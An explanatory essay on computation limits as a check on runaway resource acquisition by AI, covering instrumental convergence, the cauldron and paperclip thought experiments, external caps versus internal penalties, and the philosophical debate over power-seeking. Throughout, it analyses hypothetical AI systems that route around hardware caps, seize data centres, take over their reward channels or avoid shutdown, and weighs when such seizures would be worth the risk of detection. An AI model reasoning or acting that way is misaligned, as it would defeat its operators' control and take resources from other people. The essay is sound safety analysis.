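# Computation limits as a safeguard against runaway resource acquisition by AI systems

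## What a computation limit is and where it can be placed

A computation limit is any cap or price on the processing, memory, running time or energy that an AI system may use. Operators routinely set such limits because computers cost money and other users need them. Writers on AI safety ask whether a limit could also prevent runaway resource acquisition, in which a system gains control of matter, energy, money or computers beyond those its operators assigned to the task. Some argue that a sufficiently capable system could have reason to take over other people's computers even if its only task were to fill one cauldron with water.

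### Expected utility and instrumental goals

That argument uses a model of choice from economics. A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The expected utility of a plan is the average of those numbers, weighted by how likely the plan is to lead to each outcome. An expected utility maximiser is an agent that picks the plan with the highest expected utility.

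Suppose a robot scores 1 for a full cauldron, 0.5 for a half-full one and 0 for an empty one. Carrying buckets fills the cauldron with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves it half full, so the expected score is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. A hose fills it with probability 0.95 and otherwise bursts and leaves it empty, so the expected score is 0.95. A robot that maximises its expected score uses the hose, and would do so even if the margin were one part in a million. It would also use the hose if that flooded the cellar, because the score depends only on how full the cauldron is.

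The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture from March 2008, gave a reason to expect that an advanced AI system would act roughly as an expected-utility maximiser. Somebody who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up time and fuel without ending up better off. Other agents can exploit such an inconsistency, and a system able to rewrite its own program would have reason to remove it. According to a theorem of economics, an agent without such flaws behaves as if it maximised expected utility. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, thought this pressure weaker, at least for beliefs, because an agent that does not expect to meet a clever bookmaker, or that never bets, loses little from some incoherence and saves effort by tolerating it. The maximiser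 is best treated as an idealisation, which a real system may approximate well, badly or hardly at all.

A final goal is whatever an agent's utility function scores. An instrumental goal is one the agent pursues only because it helps with the final goal. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that a few instrumental goals would appear in sufficiently advanced systems of any design. It calls them drives, meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro's example is a chess robot whose utility function rewards only winning games against good players. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) explains that the robot needs computing power to run its search and could use money for chess books and tutors, so breaking into computers and robbing banks would both serve its goal.

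Bostrom generalized this idea and called it the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that certain intermediate goals make success more likely for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge, and people can have good instrumental reasons to do something, such as filing a tax return, without feeling an urge to do it. He included acquiring resources among these goals because mature technology could make time, space, matter and free energy (energy available to do work) useful for almost any purpose.

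Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned the claim into a small mathematical model. They divide the universe into regions, each in some state, and let the agent's utility be a sum over regions:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

At each step the agent divides its resources among the regions, and this allocation determines which actions it can take in each one. The agent follows the strategy that leads to the best final state. Extra resources can add to the available actions but never remove any, so they never hurt. They have positive value whenever the best strategy includes an action that the agent could not take without them.

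An agent's indifference to a region, which makes the region's term in the sum constant, does not protect the region. Suppose the agent can work the region in a way that preserves every resource it uses and yields new ones, as solar panels eventually generate more energy than it took to make them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call this a "cheap lunch". If it draws only on resources that the agent's main plan leaves idle, adding it to the plan does not reduce utility, and the agent may be able to use the new resources for something valuable elsewhere.

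The two researchers concede that their theorems are not difficult and apply to the world only as far as their model does. They assume that the agent finds the best strategy without using any resources on the search, and that its utility function includes no penalty for holding or using resources unless someone adds one. Computation limits are, in effect, attempts to make one of these assumptions false.

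Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite two other objections to the thesis. Mark Waser argues that cooperation and collaboration are also convergent instrumental goals, which should push intelligent systems towards ethical behaviour. Frank Tipler argues that resources are so plentiful that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply to Waser that the agent in their model trades only as long as trade yields more than seizure. Bostrom also allowed large exceptions. An agent without the technology to gather resources efficiently may find that acquiring them is not worth the effort, and one that arrives late may find that rivals already hold everything within reach. The argument is also conditional, since Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, says that *if* more resources help you play better chess, then you should try to get more. Some goals do not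 meet this condition. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the example of an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, which is close to a computation limit written into a goal.

### The Riemann machine and the paperclip maker

Two thought experiments have brought these ideas to a wider public. In the older one, engineers ask a machine to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and the machine takes over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers for the search. Benson-Tilsen and Soares credit it to Marvin Minsky, a founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), citing Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook. Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* names Minsky only as a possible source. In its version, the machine converts all the matter in the solar system, and humanity dies in the process.

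The other comes from Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). Well-meaning programmers mistakenly make manufacturing paperclips the top goal of a superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human brains in practically every field. The superintelligence turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

The paperclip maker turns matter into factories and paperclips, while the Riemann machine turns it into *computing substrate*, which is matter arranged to compute. Benson-Tilsen and Soares list computing substrate, space probes and defence systems among the things that make raw matter worth acquiring. The hypothetical ideal form of computing substrate is called computronium, which LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* defines as the most efficient possible computer processors.

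People often tell the two stories together, but the goals in them differ in a way that matters for any limit. Making as many paperclips as possible is an open-ended goal because no number of paperclips completes it. Bostrom's example of a machine that calculates decimal places of pi indefinitely is also open-ended, and more processors directly produce more digits. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is a finite goal because one correct proof completes it. The machine gathers more computers only because those it has may not be enough to find a proof.

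The obvious remedy for open-ended goals is to give the system limited ones. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a general-purpose system that carries out orders of limited scope, each of which it can complete with a bounded amount of effort. Finite goals are the main subject here because limiting the goal may not prevent runaway resource acquisition. A system told to fill a cauldron has a finite goal, but it can never be completely certain that the cauldron is full, and more computing might always make it a little more certain.

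### On the machine, in the goal, in the choice rule

A designer who wants the system to fill the cauldron and disturb nothing else can put a limit in three different places. To illustrate the difference, suppose the score is 1 for a full cauldron and 0 for anything else, so a plan's expected utility equals its probability of success. The system has three plans. It can pour the water and look once, pour and then analyse camera footage for leaks, or pour and then take over a data centre and model every way its sensors might be wrong.

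| Plan | Computer-hours | Probability that the cauldron is full | Fits a cap of 20 hours | Score at a price of 0.001 per hour | Passes a threshold of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pour and look | 1 | 0.95 | yes | 0.949 | yes |
| Pour and analyse footage | 10 | 0.97 | yes | 0.960 | yes |
| Pour and take over a data centre | 10,000 | 0.98 | no | −9.02 | yes |

With no limit anywhere, a maximiser takes over the data centre for the sake of one percentage point.

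An *external cap* is a limit that hardware, operators or law enforce, whatever goal the system pursues. Here the operators supply a computer that shuts down after 20 hours of work. The data-centre plan cannot run on that computer, so the system settles for analysing the footage. Nobody has to understand or rewrite the goal to impose such a cap. But because the goal is unchanged, the data-centre plan is still the best option under it, and the system still has a reason to look for a route to outside computers. In his 2008 lecture, Omohundro made the same point about software barriers meant to stop a system from modifying itself. He argued that an intelligent machine whose goal favours the change will treat the barrier as another problem to solve.

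An *internal limit* is a constraint or price on resources within the goal itself. As a constraint, the goal becomes "maximise the probability that the cauldron is full, using at most 20 computer-hours". As a price, it becomes

maximise P(full) − λC

where C is the number of computer-hours and λ (lambda) is the charge for each. At λ = 0.001 the data-centre plan falls far below zero and the footage plan wins. The system now gains nothing by slipping past the limit, because the limit is part of what it is trying to satisfy. The difficulty moves to the wording. C has to count computing done on rented or stolen machines, by copies of the program, or by other people acting for it, or else the cheapest plan will be one that moves the work to wherever the meter does not reach. The price has to be high enough as well. At one thousandth of the rate in the table, the data-centre plan scores 0.97000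 against 0.96999 for the footage plan, and the system is back where it began.

The last place for a limit is the rule by which the system chooses among plans. A *satisficer* accepts any plan whose expected score passes a threshold. If the threshold is 0.9, pouring and looking once passes, and the search can stop there. The data-centre plan also passes, so the rule removes the pressure towards it without forbidding it, and the system's choice depends on the order in which plans happen to come up. Arbital calls the broader aim *mild optimisation*, which means pursuing a goal without searching for the extreme best plan. Its example is an AI that, when asked for one pink car, paints one car pink and leaves the rest of the universe alone, because it is not trying very hard to raise its car-painting score.

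Arbital's list of open research problems is divided in much the same way. One entry covers limiting the machine's powers, the entries on bounded tasks and low impact concern its goal, and another covers mild optimisation. The list also gives the main reason to think users may lose little from such limits, which is that a system with a bounded task doesn't need to be as powerful as possible. A designer can also combine the three approaches. For example, a designer who is unsure whether the goal's penalty on computation is set correctly would be sensible to cap the hardware as well.

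### Computation, time, energy, money and matter

The table measured everything in computer-hours, which hides a further choice. A limit has to count something, and the candidates come apart.

"Time" can mean either the number of operations a computer performs or the time that passes on a clock. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, define computer time, in the sense used by computational complexity theory, as the number of elementary logical operations that a computation requires. A system limited to one hour of clock time can perform a thousand machine-hours of work if it can use a thousand machines at once. If the limit is instead a fixed number of operations, the system can spread them over a year and keep acting in the world throughout. Memory is a separate resource. Reilly and Lloyd describe complexity theory as resting on the trade-off between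 time and memory space, and a program can keep within a tight limit on operations by using a lot of storage for results it would otherwise have to recompute.

Every computer draws power, so a cap on energy limits how much computing any given hardware and software can do. The limit is no longer fixed once the system can improve either of them, because better algorithms and chips get more out of each joule. Omohundro expected AI systems to seek such improvements. An efficiency improvement takes effort once and benefits the system for the rest of its life, so a maximiser has reason to look for it early. An energy cap strengthens that reason by making each saved joule more valuable.

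A spending limit is broad because money can buy nearly everything else, but it has gaps. It stops a system from renting a data centre but not from using computers it doesn't have to pay for. A computation limit has a gap too, since a system with plenty of money and little computing can hire people to do its thinking, much as the chess robot hires tutors.

A computation limit is more likely to leave matter unrestricted than any other resource. Bostrom mentions backup systems and perimeter defences among the uses for surplus resources, and neither consists mainly of computation. A cauldron-filling system strictly limited to 20 hours of processing might stay within that limit and still build two walls around the cauldron.

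## Why a modest goal can still call for unlimited resources

A cauldron holds only so much water, and filling one should take a few buckets. The argument that a machine could nevertheless have a use for unlimited resources has five premises:

1. The system maximises expected utility, so it takes the better of two plans however small the margin.
2. It never assigns probability 1 to having succeeded.
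3. More resources always buy some further probability of success.
4. Nothing in the goal charges for those resources.
5. The system is able to get them.

If all five are true, the system never has a reason to stop. Even when everything looks done, it still estimates some probability that it has failed at its goal. This probability is the *residual risk*, and some plan that uses more resources would always reduce it. Because the goal rewards that reduction and doesn't penalise resource use, a maximiser prefers the plan to stopping, and it has the means to carry it out.

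The argument depends on every premise, so a limit only has to make one of them false. An external cap targets premise 5, a penalty on resource use targets premise 4, and a rule that accepts good-enough plans targets premise 1.

### Cromwell's rule and three modest goals

Statisticians call premise 2 Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to think it possible that it was mistaken. The rule rests on Bayes' theorem, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Let H be the hypothesis that the cauldron is full and E something the robot observes:

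P(H | E) = P(E | H) P(H) / [P(E | H) P(H) + P(E | not H) P(not H)]

If P(H) is exactly 1, then P(not H) is 0 and the fraction equals 1 for any E. A robot that started out certain the cauldron was full would stay certain even while water ran across the floor. A designer who wants the robot to notice leaks has to leave it some doubt, and evidence that could also appear when the cauldron isn't full will never remove that doubt entirely.

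The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky took the cauldron example from Disney's version of *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, in which Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron and it floods the workshop. In Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, the broomstick scores 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by 1 p.m. and 0 otherwise. This goal looks limited because it concerns one small region, has a deadline, and takes only a little work to achieve. But the broomstick maximises its *expected* score, and it can't be certain that the cauldron is full, since its camera may be faulty or its memory corrupted. Another bucket makes it slightly more probable that the cauldron is full, so there can be an endless series of plans, each more laborious and slightly better than the last.

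Strictly speaking, the broomstick has no best plan if the series of ever-better plans is endless. In Arbital's account, the series ends at the maximum effort the broomstick can exert. The deadline does not end it, because the broomstick can use more buckets or computers at once.

Arbital's *Mild optimization* makes the same point with the example of a pink car. The goal scores 1 if at least one car is pink, and further pink cars add nothing. A plan with a 0.9999 probability of producing a pink car still ranks above a plan with 0.999. The maximiser will therefore convert all reachable matter into pink cars if doing so makes it slightly more likely that at least one car is pink.

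The entry also states that a maximising agent will use up all the energy in the universe if, for every prospect it could settle for, there is another that it prefers and that takes one more erg (a ten-millionth of a joule) to achieve. If the agent stopped with an erg to spare, it would be passing up a better plan, however slight the improvement, so it would not be maximising. This condition is strong, however, and it fails if there is a plan that no further energy improves, or a point beyond which further energy does harm, for example because the waste heat boils the cauldron dry.

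Bostrom's version, in chapter 8 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014), is an AI that is told to make a million paperclips and keeps recounting them. *Superintelligence 12*, part of an online reading guide to the book, retells the case with ten paperclips. Once the agent appears to have made them, trying to become more certain that there are ten is always worth more to it than doing nothing. Bostrom calls the result *infrastructure profusion*, in which an AI turns most resources into infrastructure for its goal at humanity's expense. If the order is for *exactly* a million, making spare paperclips doesn't help, so the extra effort has to go into inspecting and counting. The AI then needs more sensors and computers, which makes it more like the Riemann machine than like Bostrom's earlier paperclip maker.

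A system with a modest overall goal can also contain parts with open-ended goals. Arbital warns that a system with a well-bounded task may contain a subprocess that tries to improve memory efficiency "as far as possible".

### Ten checks on one cauldron

Suppose a full cauldron scores 1 and anything else scores 0. The robot has poured the water and estimates a 0.001 risk that the cauldron is not full. It can now run a series of independent checks, each of which removes 90% of the remaining risk. After n checks the risk is 0.001 × 0.1ⁿ, and the nth check has added 9 × 10⁻⁽ⁿ⁺³⁾ to the expected score.

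| Checks carried out | Residual risk | Gain from the latest check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | – |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0009 |
| 2 | 0.00001 | 0.00009 |
| 5 | 10⁻⁸ | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10 | 10⁻¹³ | 9 × 10⁻¹³ |

The first check adds 0.0009 and the tenth adds about 9 × 10⁻¹³. Every check adds something, so a maximiser never stops, although even a tiny penalty per check would make it stop early.

A check raises the probability that the cauldron is full only because the robot can act on what it finds. Each check in the table has to catch nine tenths of the remaining faults in time for the robot to repair them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) gives the general principle, which goes back to a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good. Free information never lowers the expected utility of a maximiser, because the agent can always ignore it and act as it would have anyway. The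 robot therefore has no reason to turn down a free check, and it has a reason to carry out any check that might change what it does.

Checking a cauldron ten times is harmless, but making the checks independent takes resources. If every check runs on the same computer, a memory fault can spoil them all, so repeating them will not bring the risk below the chance of such a fault. To reduce the risk further, the robot needs a different kind of sensor, a second computer, and eventually protection against earthquakes and inquisitive people. The steady 90% is only an assumption that keeps the arithmetic simple, and the effect of real computation on the probability has to be measured.

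The gains in the table, continued forever, add up to exactly 0.001, which is the residual risk. The robot therefore can't gain more than that, however much it seizes. Several of the objections below depend on this limit.

### Two formal models

Benson-Tilsen and Soares model an agent that divides its resources among separate regions of a universe, and they prove conditions under which it will exploit a region it does not care about. Let u be the best score the agent can reach elsewhere without extra resources. Suppose the region offers a "cheap lunch", meaning that working it returns at least as many resources as it uses. Suppose also that the resources returned would make possible a strategy elsewhere that scores more than u, and that this strategy leaves unused the resources needed to start the cheap lunch. Then every optimal strategy extracts resources from the region. The same holds for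 a region the agent does care about if the better strategy scores more than u + Δu, where Δu is the difference in value to the agent between the region's best and worst states.

The agent will therefore leave a region alone only if using it would consume at least as many resources as it yields, if the resources gained would improve nothing elsewhere, or if the agent values leaving the region alone at least as much as that improvement. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that the first condition would protect Earth, because each square metre of land receives on the order of 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and plants and other biomass hold roughly another 10⁸ joules per square metre.

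Their example is a toy world called the Bit Universe, in which every region is a row of cells marked 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 to gain one unit of energy, which permanently turns the cell into an X, or spend one unit to flip a 0 to a 1 or back. It wants as many 1s as possible, with some regions counting for more than others. If one region counts for nothing and there are enough 0s elsewhere to be worth flipping, every optimal strategy burns all of that region's cells, or all but one. If the region does count for something, the agent still changes it, burning or flipping all but at most one of its 0s.

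The goal in the Bit Universe is open-ended, and nothing in the model is uncertain. If the same agent only had to set one particular cell to 1, it would need to burn just one cell for energy. After that, burning more cells could not raise its score, so the theorem would no longer apply. Some optimal strategies would keep burning cells and others would stop, and the model does not determine which the agent follows. A modest goal therefore gives the agent no reason for runaway resource acquisition when nothing is uncertain. Premise 2 restores that reason, because when some risk remains, resources from another region can always improve the score a little.

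In the cauldron example, that improvement is at most 0.001. By the same theorem, an agent whose utility function gave even slightly more weight than that to the state of other people's land could have enough reason to stay off that land. But the designer would have to attach the weight to the right thing, because an agent that cares about a region in the wrong way rearranges it, as in the Bit Universe.

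Benson-Tilsen and Soares's proofs assume that there are finitely many states and actions, that the agent can predict results exactly, that its score is the sum of the scores for each region, and that it stands outside the world it acts on. They say their model is unsuited to working out when an agent with limited computing power would start trying to acquire resources.

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) analyses an idealised agent that has to learn its goal from what it observes. In reinforcement learning, trainers send a program a number, the reward, and the program learns to act in ways that bring high rewards. Suppose the trainers send a high number whenever the cauldron is full. These observations are consistent with two goals, keeping the cauldron full and receiving high numbers. Since a full cauldron and a high number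 always come together, no observation can rule out the second goal. The agent then has a reason to take control of the channel through which the number arrives.

An agent whose modest goal is to keep receiving a steady high number could also use unlimited resources, for the same reason as in the cauldron example. The signal has a maximum and takes almost no resources to send, but somebody may switch it off or a component may wear out. The probability that it will continue therefore never reaches 1, and more guards and spare parts can always raise it a little. In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with the survival of humanity.

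That conclusion depends on assumptions about what the agent can do. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* lists several of them. One is that the agent has a rich range of possible actions, which is false for a program that can take only a few restricted ones. Another is that a sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a less capable one in any winnable game. Together these assumptions nearly restate premise 5, so they are unlikely to persuade a reader who doubts that the system could get the resources.

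### Rounding, delay and the risk of getting caught

Real computers store numbers to a limited precision, but whether this hides the gain from further checks depends on how the program stores the probability. The largest ordinary 64-bit number below 1 is about 1 − 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶. If the robot stores its probability of success in that format, the value rounds to exactly 1 after fourteen checks, and the fifteenth appears to gain nothing. A program that stores the probability of *failure* can represent values down to about 10⁻³⁰⁸, enough for roughly three hundred checks, and one that stores the logarithm of that probability can continue almost indefinitely. Even when rounding hides the gain, it produces only a tie between stopping and continuing. A robot whose probability has rounded to 1 has also broken Cromwell's rule, so it can no longer learn of a leak.

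Impatience looks more promising. Suppose a full cauldron loses one ten-thousandth of its value for every check the robot makes before declaring the job done. With no checks, the expected score is 0.999. With one, it is 0.9999 × 0.9999, or about 0.99980. With two, it drops to about 0.99979, so the robot checks once and stops. The philosopher Gallow gives an everyday example in *Instrumental Divergence*. An agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to hoard resources or develop new technology first, because that would keep you waiting. *Superintelligence 12* also lists short time horizons, and goals that take few resources to fulfil, among the factors that make long-term investment in infrastructure less worthwhile.

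Discounting penalizes only delay, however. If the score depends only on the state of the cauldron at 1 p.m., every plan is discounted equally, so the robot loses nothing by continuing to check until then. If delay does lower the score, discounting gives the robot a reason to acquire more computers, provided it can get them quickly, because ten computers can run ten checks at once.

*Superintelligence 12* also mentions risk-averse preferences as a possible remedy. They cannot help with a goal that is either met or not met, because the plan most likely to succeed is then also the least risky.

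Acquisition can itself go wrong, and here the ceiling on gains matters a great deal. Suppose that seizing a data centre would bring the residual risk from 0.001 down to r, but that with probability d the owners notice and empty the cauldron in retaliation. The seizure is worth attempting only if

(1 − d)(1 − r) > 0.999

Even if the data centre removed all remaining doubt (r = 0), the robot would accept at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of provoking the owners, and after ten checks at most one in ten trillion. A maximiser with a nearly completed task should therefore avoid anything with more than a tiny chance of undoing the work. An open-ended goal doesn't give this protection, because the potential gain can be large enough to justify a large risk.

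This protection, however, works only if a failed attempt to gain resources would leave the cauldron empty. If the owners respond by switching the robot off and leaving the water in place, the robot loses only the chance to make further checks, and it had no other use for its time. A sufficiently capable system might also have safe ways to gain resources, such as renting idle machines, or might expect to seize them with no real danger of being discovered. And if the most likely remaining cause of failure is that a person will tip the cauldron over, taking control away from people reduces the risk that the robot is trying to reduce. Timidity therefore makes reckless acquisition unlikely, but it gives the robot no reason to refuse resources that it can acquire safely, even if it doesn't need them.

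### Whether real systems maximise anything

Philosophers and engineers doubt Premise 1 more often than the other premises. Tarsney assumes it in his own proofs but calls it "undeniably a substantive assumption", and he is sceptical of the argument that exposure to sure losses would push advanced systems towards it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, also says it is not obvious that artificial agents are well described as having goals and optimising them. He cites work by Adam Bales on whether advanced AI would become immune to exploitation.

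Benson-Tilsen and Soares grant that literal maximisation is intractable in any realistic environment, and that practical programs have to rely on heuristics and approximations. But they argue that if a perfect maximiser would find a way to strip a region of its resources, a powerful system that roughly approximates one would very likely do the same *if it could work out how*.

This reply is convincing for large gains but much less convincing for the small ones that the cauldron case depends on. Suppose a system's estimates of its own chances are typically off by 0.0001. It can reliably detect the benefit of the first check, but by the fifth it is comparing differences roughly a thousand times smaller than its errors, so its choice between stopping and continuing is close to arbitrary. A rough maximiser would not follow the logic to the tenth check, let alone to a takeover, but it would have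 no principled reason to stop either. Its behaviour would depend on habits from training, which are not part of the argument's premises.

The psychologist Steven Pinker has a different objection, which *Superintelligence 12* quotes. He thinks stories of AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, whereas being smart is not the same as wanting something. This is a fair objection to the idea that machines would lust for domination, but that idea is not among the five premises. The broomstick's goal is one full cauldron, and it takes the rest of the world's water only as a means to that goal.

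Thorstad challenges premise 4 on the grounds that agents generally have several goals and will not sacrifice all the others to one. He writes that money would help with many of his own aims, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of other people. Such an agent already counts stealing resources against a plan, even if its task doesn't tell it to. Thorstad thinks that language models may resemble people in this respect. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect every living human with tumours to speed up the research. The model refused, and gave saving lives and avoiding unnecessary harm as its reasons.

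That exchange shows that a model can recognise what an instruction leaves unsaid. It is weak evidence of how a system behaves when it has tools, a long task and an obstacle in its way, because describing the right choice in a conversation is easier than making it during a task. Thorstad's broader point is harder to dismiss. He argues that the cauldron case's bare 0-to-1 score dates from a time when people expected to program goals by hand, and that a system that learns its goals from enormous amounts of human writing may never have one so simple. He accepts that some misalignment will arise and go undetected, but he asks for an argument that it would be extreme, for instance that an agent would value its task more than avoiding the disempowerment of humanity.

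### Is power-seeking the default?

Bostrom and Omohundro claimed that agents with almost any goal would tend to grab resources, not just an agent with a badly specified goal of filling a cauldron. Philosophers have been arguing about this claim since at least 2024, and much of the disagreement is over what exactly would need to be proved.

Thorstad separates three claims that often appear together: that power would improve an agent's chances of reaching its goal, that many agents are likely to pursue power, and that they are likely to pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Arguments for catastrophe need the third claim but usually support only the first. Gallow similarly objects to inferring that something is worth pursuing because it would be useful. Being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he won't try to become one because of the time it would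 take and the likelihood of failure.

The dispute turned mathematical over the question of what can be predicted about an agent whose goals are unknown. Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia and draws her desires at random from all possible desires, without favouring any outcome. For any single decision between two options with different expected consequences, she is then exactly as likely to prefer either. With three or more options a slight bias appears towards those that leave less to chance. He measures how little an option leaves to chance by

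‖P‖ = √(p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

where the p's are the probabilities of the possible outcomes. A sure thing scores 1, a coin toss about 0.71, and an even spread over three outcomes about 0.58. In one of his illustrations with three options, Sia picks the most predictable about 38% of the time and the least predictable about 29%.

Gallow doubts that a bias towards leaving less to chance leads to resource acquisition, though it resembles the broomstick with its extra buckets. If Sia made herself more intelligent, she would probably leave *more* to chance, because she cannot foresee what a smarter version of herself would choose. When decisions come in sequence, he finds two further biases, one towards keeping her present desires and one towards choices that leave more choices open later. In a plan to gain power, the bias towards keeping choices open can conflict with the bias towards leaving less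 to chance. More plans begin with a step that opens up options, so an agent with random desires is more likely to prefer one of them, but such plans are also less predictable. Gallow told readers of an earlier draft that he had no idea which effect would be stronger in the case they had raised.

In reply to Gallow and an earlier version of Thorstad's paper, Tarsney tries to defend what he thinks is right in the original idea. He describes each situation by the set of *lotteries* open to the agent, where a lottery assigns probabilities to final outcomes. One situation gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and more. A maximiser with a randomly generated utility function is then more likely to choose the more powerful situation. If the extra options extend the range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose that situation, and will accept some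 sufficiently small risk to reach it. Tarsney suggests that all-purpose resources such as money, energy and computing could expand an agent's options in this way, though he admits that this idealises them.

He also proves a limit on such predictions, which an example with four possible outcomes illustrates. In the first situation, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that finds one outcome terrible and the rest excellent can guarantee an excellent outcome in the first situation, but has at most a 5/6 chance of one in the second. An agent that finds one outcome excellent and the rest worthless has at most a 1/3 chance of getting the excellent outcome in the first situation and a 1/2 chance in the second. Which situation gives an agent more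 power therefore depends on what it wants, so no complete ranking by power can predict the choices of agents about which nothing is known.

An AI that has already filled its cauldron is like an agent with only one terrible outcome to avoid. Nearly everything that could happen suits it equally well, and it has a use for power only to prevent a few mishaps.

Thorstad's 2026 paper concentrates on a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), who showed that most ways of assigning rewards to states favour keeping options open, and hence avoiding shutdown. He replies with a thought experiment called Dreamland, in which the single shutdown state is replaced by a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, that the agent can wander among but never leave. By the theorem's way of counting, most agents would choose to enter. If they would, designers have an easy way to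 make agents harmless. But if a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland amounts to shutdown, then counting options is a poor guide to behaviour. Thorstad also denies that we can learn much about an agent's actual goals by counting the possible ones. If he could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, most rearrangements of his values would lead him to choose one of the crimes, yet he does not think he avoided such values by luck.

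Other philosophers dispute different steps in the argument. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Nate Sharadin argues that Bostrom needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and that the existing accounts do not yield the dangerous conclusion. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, which conflicts with the one item on Bostrom's list that Gallow upheld.

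Most of these objections apply to predictions made without knowing an agent's goal. They have little force against the cauldron case, where the goal is known and directly gives the broomstick a reason to want more resources. A broomstick that values only water has nothing to gain from Dreamland. But because the case depends on a specific goal, it shows only what one sort of agent would do and cannot support the general thesis. Tarsney also notes that he has given no argument that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random.

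The dispute matters for the cauldron example on the question of how much power is worth having. Tarsney thinks his results predict most for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about practically any outcome. He writes that such power would tempt most maximisers unless seeking it had very serious downsides or their prospects without it were already very good. In a world of many competing powers, where seeking more is risky and closes off other options, he expects the convergence thesis to predict relatively little. A system whose cauldron is full with probability 0.999 already has very good prospects. It would seek control of the world only if doing so posed almost no risk to the cauldron, so its behaviour depends mainly on how capable it is and how well other people guard their computers.

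## How far more computation lowers the chance of failure

Premise 3 requires that more computing power always raises the probability of success, at least slightly. That depends on the return curve of computing power, which describes how the chance of error falls as computing power increases.

### Primes, samples and a stained lens

A little more computation greatly lowers the chance of error in testing whether a large number is prime. The Miller–Rabin test, which Gary Miller devised in 1976 and Michael Rabin turned into a randomised method in 1980, does a short calculation using a random number called a base. A prime passes with every base, but a composite number, one with smaller factors, passes with at most a quarter of them, so its chance of passing k rounds with fresh random bases is at most 4⁻ᵏ. That is less than one in a million after ten rounds and less than one in a trillion after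 twenty.

Suppose the computer gives a wrong result without warning in one run out of a trillion. After twenty rounds, a computer error is more likely than a mathematical one, and a twenty-first round reduces only the smaller risk. For numbers below 2⁶⁴, the mathematical risk reaches zero. Mathematicians have verified that using the twelve primes from 2 to 37 as bases exposes every composite number in that range, so a thirteenth base would not lower the risk further.

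Random sampling pays much less. A robot that wants to know how often cauldrons crack overnight can simulate many nights and count the cracks. If the true frequency is p, the typical error of its estimate after n independent simulations is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

The random errors of separate simulations partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of n. Dividing that total by n gives the error in the estimate, which therefore shrinks as 1/√n. To make the estimate ten times as precise, the robot has to run a hundred times as many simulations. Estimating a small p to within a tenth of its value takes about 100/p simulations, which is 100,000 for a risk of 0.001. For the risk of 10⁻¹³ that remained after ten checks, it is 10¹⁵, so a system that insisted on confirming that figure by simulation would have a use for a great many computers.

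Errors that every check shares do not shrink at all. Say the robot looks at the cauldron through a camera, and each look catches 90% of ordinary faults in time to repair them. But 1% of the initial risk of 0.001 comes from cases in which a stain on the lens looks like a waterline. After n looks, the remaining risk is

0.00001 + 0.00099 × 0.1ⁿ

More looks shrink the second term towards zero and never touch the first.

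| Repetitions | Chance that a composite passes the primality test, at most | Typical sampling error (p = 0.5) | Remaining risk with a stained lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.000109 |
| 10 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.16 | 0.00001 |
| 100 | 6 × 10⁻⁶¹ | 0.05 | 0.00001 |
| 10,000 | below 10⁻⁶⁰⁰⁰ | 0.005 | 0.00001 |

Many real checks overlap only partly. If every pair of n measurements has correlation ρ, statisticians count them as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent measurements, a number that never exceeds 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.1, ten thousand measurements count as slightly fewer than ten independent ones.

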